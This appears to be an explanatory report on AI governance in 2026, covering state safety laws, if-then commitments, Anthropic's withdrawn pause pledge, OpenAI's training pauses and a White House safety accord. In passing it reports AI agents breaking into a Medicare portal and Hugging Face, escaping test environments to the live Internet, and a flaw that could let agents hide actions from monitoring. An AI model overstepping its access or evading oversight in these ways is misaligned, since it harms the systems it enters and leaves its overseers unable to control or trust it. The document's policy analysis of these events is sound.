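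The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a recent example of why people fear abuse. Winter and Bullock write that the government appears to have misused powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation. They also point out that in a real emergency, people might want officials to act just as quickly. Because of this tension, they leave wider emergency powers out of their plan and suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

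Flexible rules also shift decisions from legislators to officials, and sometimes skip public consultation. Winter and Bullock accept that this weakens democratic control, but think an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something worse, such as a secret state project set up in a panic. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, thought it would be very hard to build up expert staff because the US Supreme Court had just ruled, on 29 June, that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If each new president can dismantle what the last one built, preparation is less valuable.

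Others think private bodies could do most of the regulating. The policy analyst Dean Ball has proposed that such bodies set standards for AI companies and check that the companies follow them, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar. Winter and Bullock like these ideas but note that both need a competent government office to license the private regulators. A group of companies also can't force a competitor to follow its standards.

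People who want strict rules immediately object that preparation is not enough. Bullock answers that even by their standards, preparation would be better than the status quo, and *Radical Optionality* adds that it has a much better chance than strict rules of becoming law. Both replies are fair, but a well-informed government could still act too late. If an agency learns that a model is dangerous but has no power to stop its release, it must wait for a legislature to act. The European Union needed about eight months just to postpone some deadlines.

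The libertarian complaint is hard to satisfy together with the complaint from supporters of strict rules. Winter and Bullock can answer the fear of abuse because most of their measures only give the government information, but information alone doesn't let the government stop anything. One compromise is a power that officials can use only in a defined emergency, like the temporary suspensions in the FRONTIER Act.

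### What three states will be able to learn

Three American states have enacted parts of this programme. All three require developers of the most capable models to maintain safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | In force | What officials or the public can learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | safety frameworks, critical incidents within 15 days, warnings from protected employees | protects only employees who work on catastrophic risk |
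| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | safety frameworks, critical incidents within 72 hours, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | defines incidents narrowly |
| Illinois' SB 315 | start of 2027 | much the same, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | audits test compliance with a framework the company wrote |

New York's law goes furthest in building a permanent institution. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, DIGIT, will receive the reports, and the largest developers must register with it and pay its costs. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes a new $55 million research centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's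 *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York is therefore more likely than most governments to have staff who read what companies submit.

The quarterly summaries are well aimed, because the known agent break-ins of 2026 began during developers' own tests and training. The duty to report incidents is much weaker than its 72-hour deadline suggests. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits "critical safety incidents" to four categories: someone interferes with or steals a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed as a result; a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) materializes and causes harm; a developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed; or a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

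The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal probably fits none of these. It injured nobody, and no one has reported that the agent deceived OpenAI when it exploited a weakness in the website. California's law uses the same definition and had been in force for more than five months when the break-in happened. The 72-hour deadline also starts only when the company has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so it doesn't help with incidents in records that nobody has read. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report any loss of control, even without damage, would fit the events of 2026 much better.

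New York can fine AI developers more easily than it can stop them from releasing a dangerous model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own safety framework. Only companies with revenue of at least $500 million a year are subject to all the duties, and they take in more than $1 million a day. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, requires developers to assess and disclose such risks but doesn't include the ban.

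The law is also less flexible than Winter and Bullock wanted, because the statute itself sets the thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million. From 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual report that can recommend changes, but the legislature does not have to adopt them.

These laws give some force to promises that developers used to make voluntarily. They may also encourage developers to promise less, because a developer that makes fewer commitments has fewer to break. New York lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In Illinois, an auditor could find that a company had fully complied with its framework even if the framework was weak.

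### If-then commitments

*Radical Optionality* recommends if-then commitments to avoid premature rules. In such a commitment, a company or government promises now to take a specified safety measure if it observes a specified capability or event. People who disagree about the future can sometimes agree on such a promise, because someone who thinks the event will never happen expects to give up nothing.

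A good commitment needs a trigger that people will recognise, a measure that will be ready in time, and a check by someone with no interest in overlooking the trigger. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it won't release the model until outside experts have tried and failed to get that help from it. Without the outside experts, the developer would decide for itself whether its safeguards were good enough, when it had the most to lose from a delay.

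OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities works partly in this way. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. The policy had a trigger and a measure, but OpenAI itself decided whether the model had reached the level and which safeguards to apply.

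A commitment works only if all its parts work, so it can be less reliable than any one of them. Suppose tests recognise a dangerous ability 80 percent of the time, the safeguard is ready 70 percent of the time, and the company keeps its word half of the time. If these chances are independent, the commitment works 28 percent of the time. Improving the tests until they catch 95 percent of cases raises that to only 33 percent, while making the company 90 percent likely to keep its word raises it to 50 percent.

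A company may make the promise sincerely and still have good reason to break it later. Economists call this time inconsistency. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a company a quarter of its yearly revenue, and breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion in lost trust and departing staff. With revenue of $1 billion, the company would keep its promise, because the pause would cost only $250 million. With revenue of $20 billion, the pause would cost $5 billion and the company would break its promise. A larger company also has more trust to lose, but the cost of breaking the promise would have to grow about as fast as revenue to keep the promise credible.

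### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known if-then commitment in AI was in Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and Anthropic would pause if those safeguards weren't ready. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The commitment worked in that case, but the safeguards were ready, so Anthropic didn't have to delay the model for long, if at all.

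In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stops and a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a few weeks later, the public is hardly safer, and a company that cares about safety has lost influence. Openly withdrawing the promise is also better than quietly ignoring it, because governments and customers then know not to rely on it.

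But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a commitment that lapses when competitors are close is of little use in an industry where developers often overtake one another. A company with a clear lead loses least by pausing, so the new condition keeps the pledge mainly where it is easiest to honour. The argument about competitors also applies only to some dangers. Criminals who can't misuse one developer's powerful model can turn to a competitor's, but a developer can prevent its own agents from breaking out of a test by stopping the test, whatever its competitors do.

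Anthropic's experience therefore gives good reason to doubt that companies will keep unilateral promises of open-ended pauses. It is weaker evidence about commitments that require little sacrifice from a company, or that a law imposes on all companies at once.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training within six months of the news site Transformer's report on Anthropic's decision, which was titled "The end of voluntary pauses". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had done so after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that it had moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for models OpenAI planned to release. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

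The company paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the Internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for ways out of its closed test environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live Internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, with no Internet access for the models.

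At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had raised concerns about its safety and alignment, according to Sunil's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (2026). The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised it to do. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI had planned the cancelled release for October, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new model.

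Anthropic acted too, even without its old pledge. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These cases are evidence against a strong version of premise 1, the claim that nobody can change course late. OpenAI halted its own training despite strong competition and enormous investment. It could do so because it ran the models on its own computers and didn't need anyone else's consent.

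However, the pauses were short. If competitors overtake a model in about six months, 11 days is roughly 6 percent of that period. Anthropic's old pledge would have required it to wait until the safeguards were ready, which could have taken a year or more. OpenAI's willingness to accept a small loss is weak evidence that it would accept a large one.

The pauses also came after the harm. OpenAI didn't notice the June break-in at the Medicare portal for weeks, so even a pledge to pause after any break-in would have made no difference that month.

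OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. An outside check before the restart would have given the public a better reason to believe the pause had worked.

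### Tools for slowing down together

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, called for tools that could slow AI development to be ready before anyone needed them. Winter and Bullock mostly want governments to know more, while the letter is about being able to slow the whole industry, the step that companies find hardest.

Companies that would each refuse to pause AI development alone may agree to pause together. Suppose that pausing alone would cost a developer $10 billion because its customers would leave, while pausing with its competitors would cost $2 billion. If the developer values the added safety at $4 billion, it will join a joint pause but won't pause alone. It may still be tempted to cheat to win its competitors' customers, so the agreement needs a way to verify that everyone has paused.

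Some of the preparation would involve competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. An agreement to delay new models could look like a cartel. *Radical Optionality* suggests clarifying that AI companies may share certain safety information without breaking that law. Coordinating the pace of development would probably need a broader exemption, and officials would have to write it narrowly enough that companies couldn't use it to keep prices high. Drafting the exemption in advance would take few resources, and companies may not have time to wait for it during a crisis.

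In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Neither company committed to slowing down on a schedule. Evaluators could still make a later joint pause easier to verify, if they are free to report what they see.

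The White House accord of 29 September is broader but also voluntary. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. In December the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

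| Date | What the six companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are meant partly to keep models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways, so they address the 2026 break-ins more directly than the incident definitions in California and New York do. The deadlines are also close, so the public will soon see whether the companies met them. But each company hires its own auditor, and a company that misses a deadline or leaves the accord faces no legal penalty from the government. The accord also sets no conditions under which anyone would have to slow down.

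New York law may make the accord partly enforceable. It requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national standards and the industry's agreed best practices, and the accord's minimum standards could arguably count as either. If a developer writes them into its framework and then ignores them, the attorney general can sue. A developer could try to avoid this by describing the accord in vaguer terms, and DIGIT's reviewers would have to notice.
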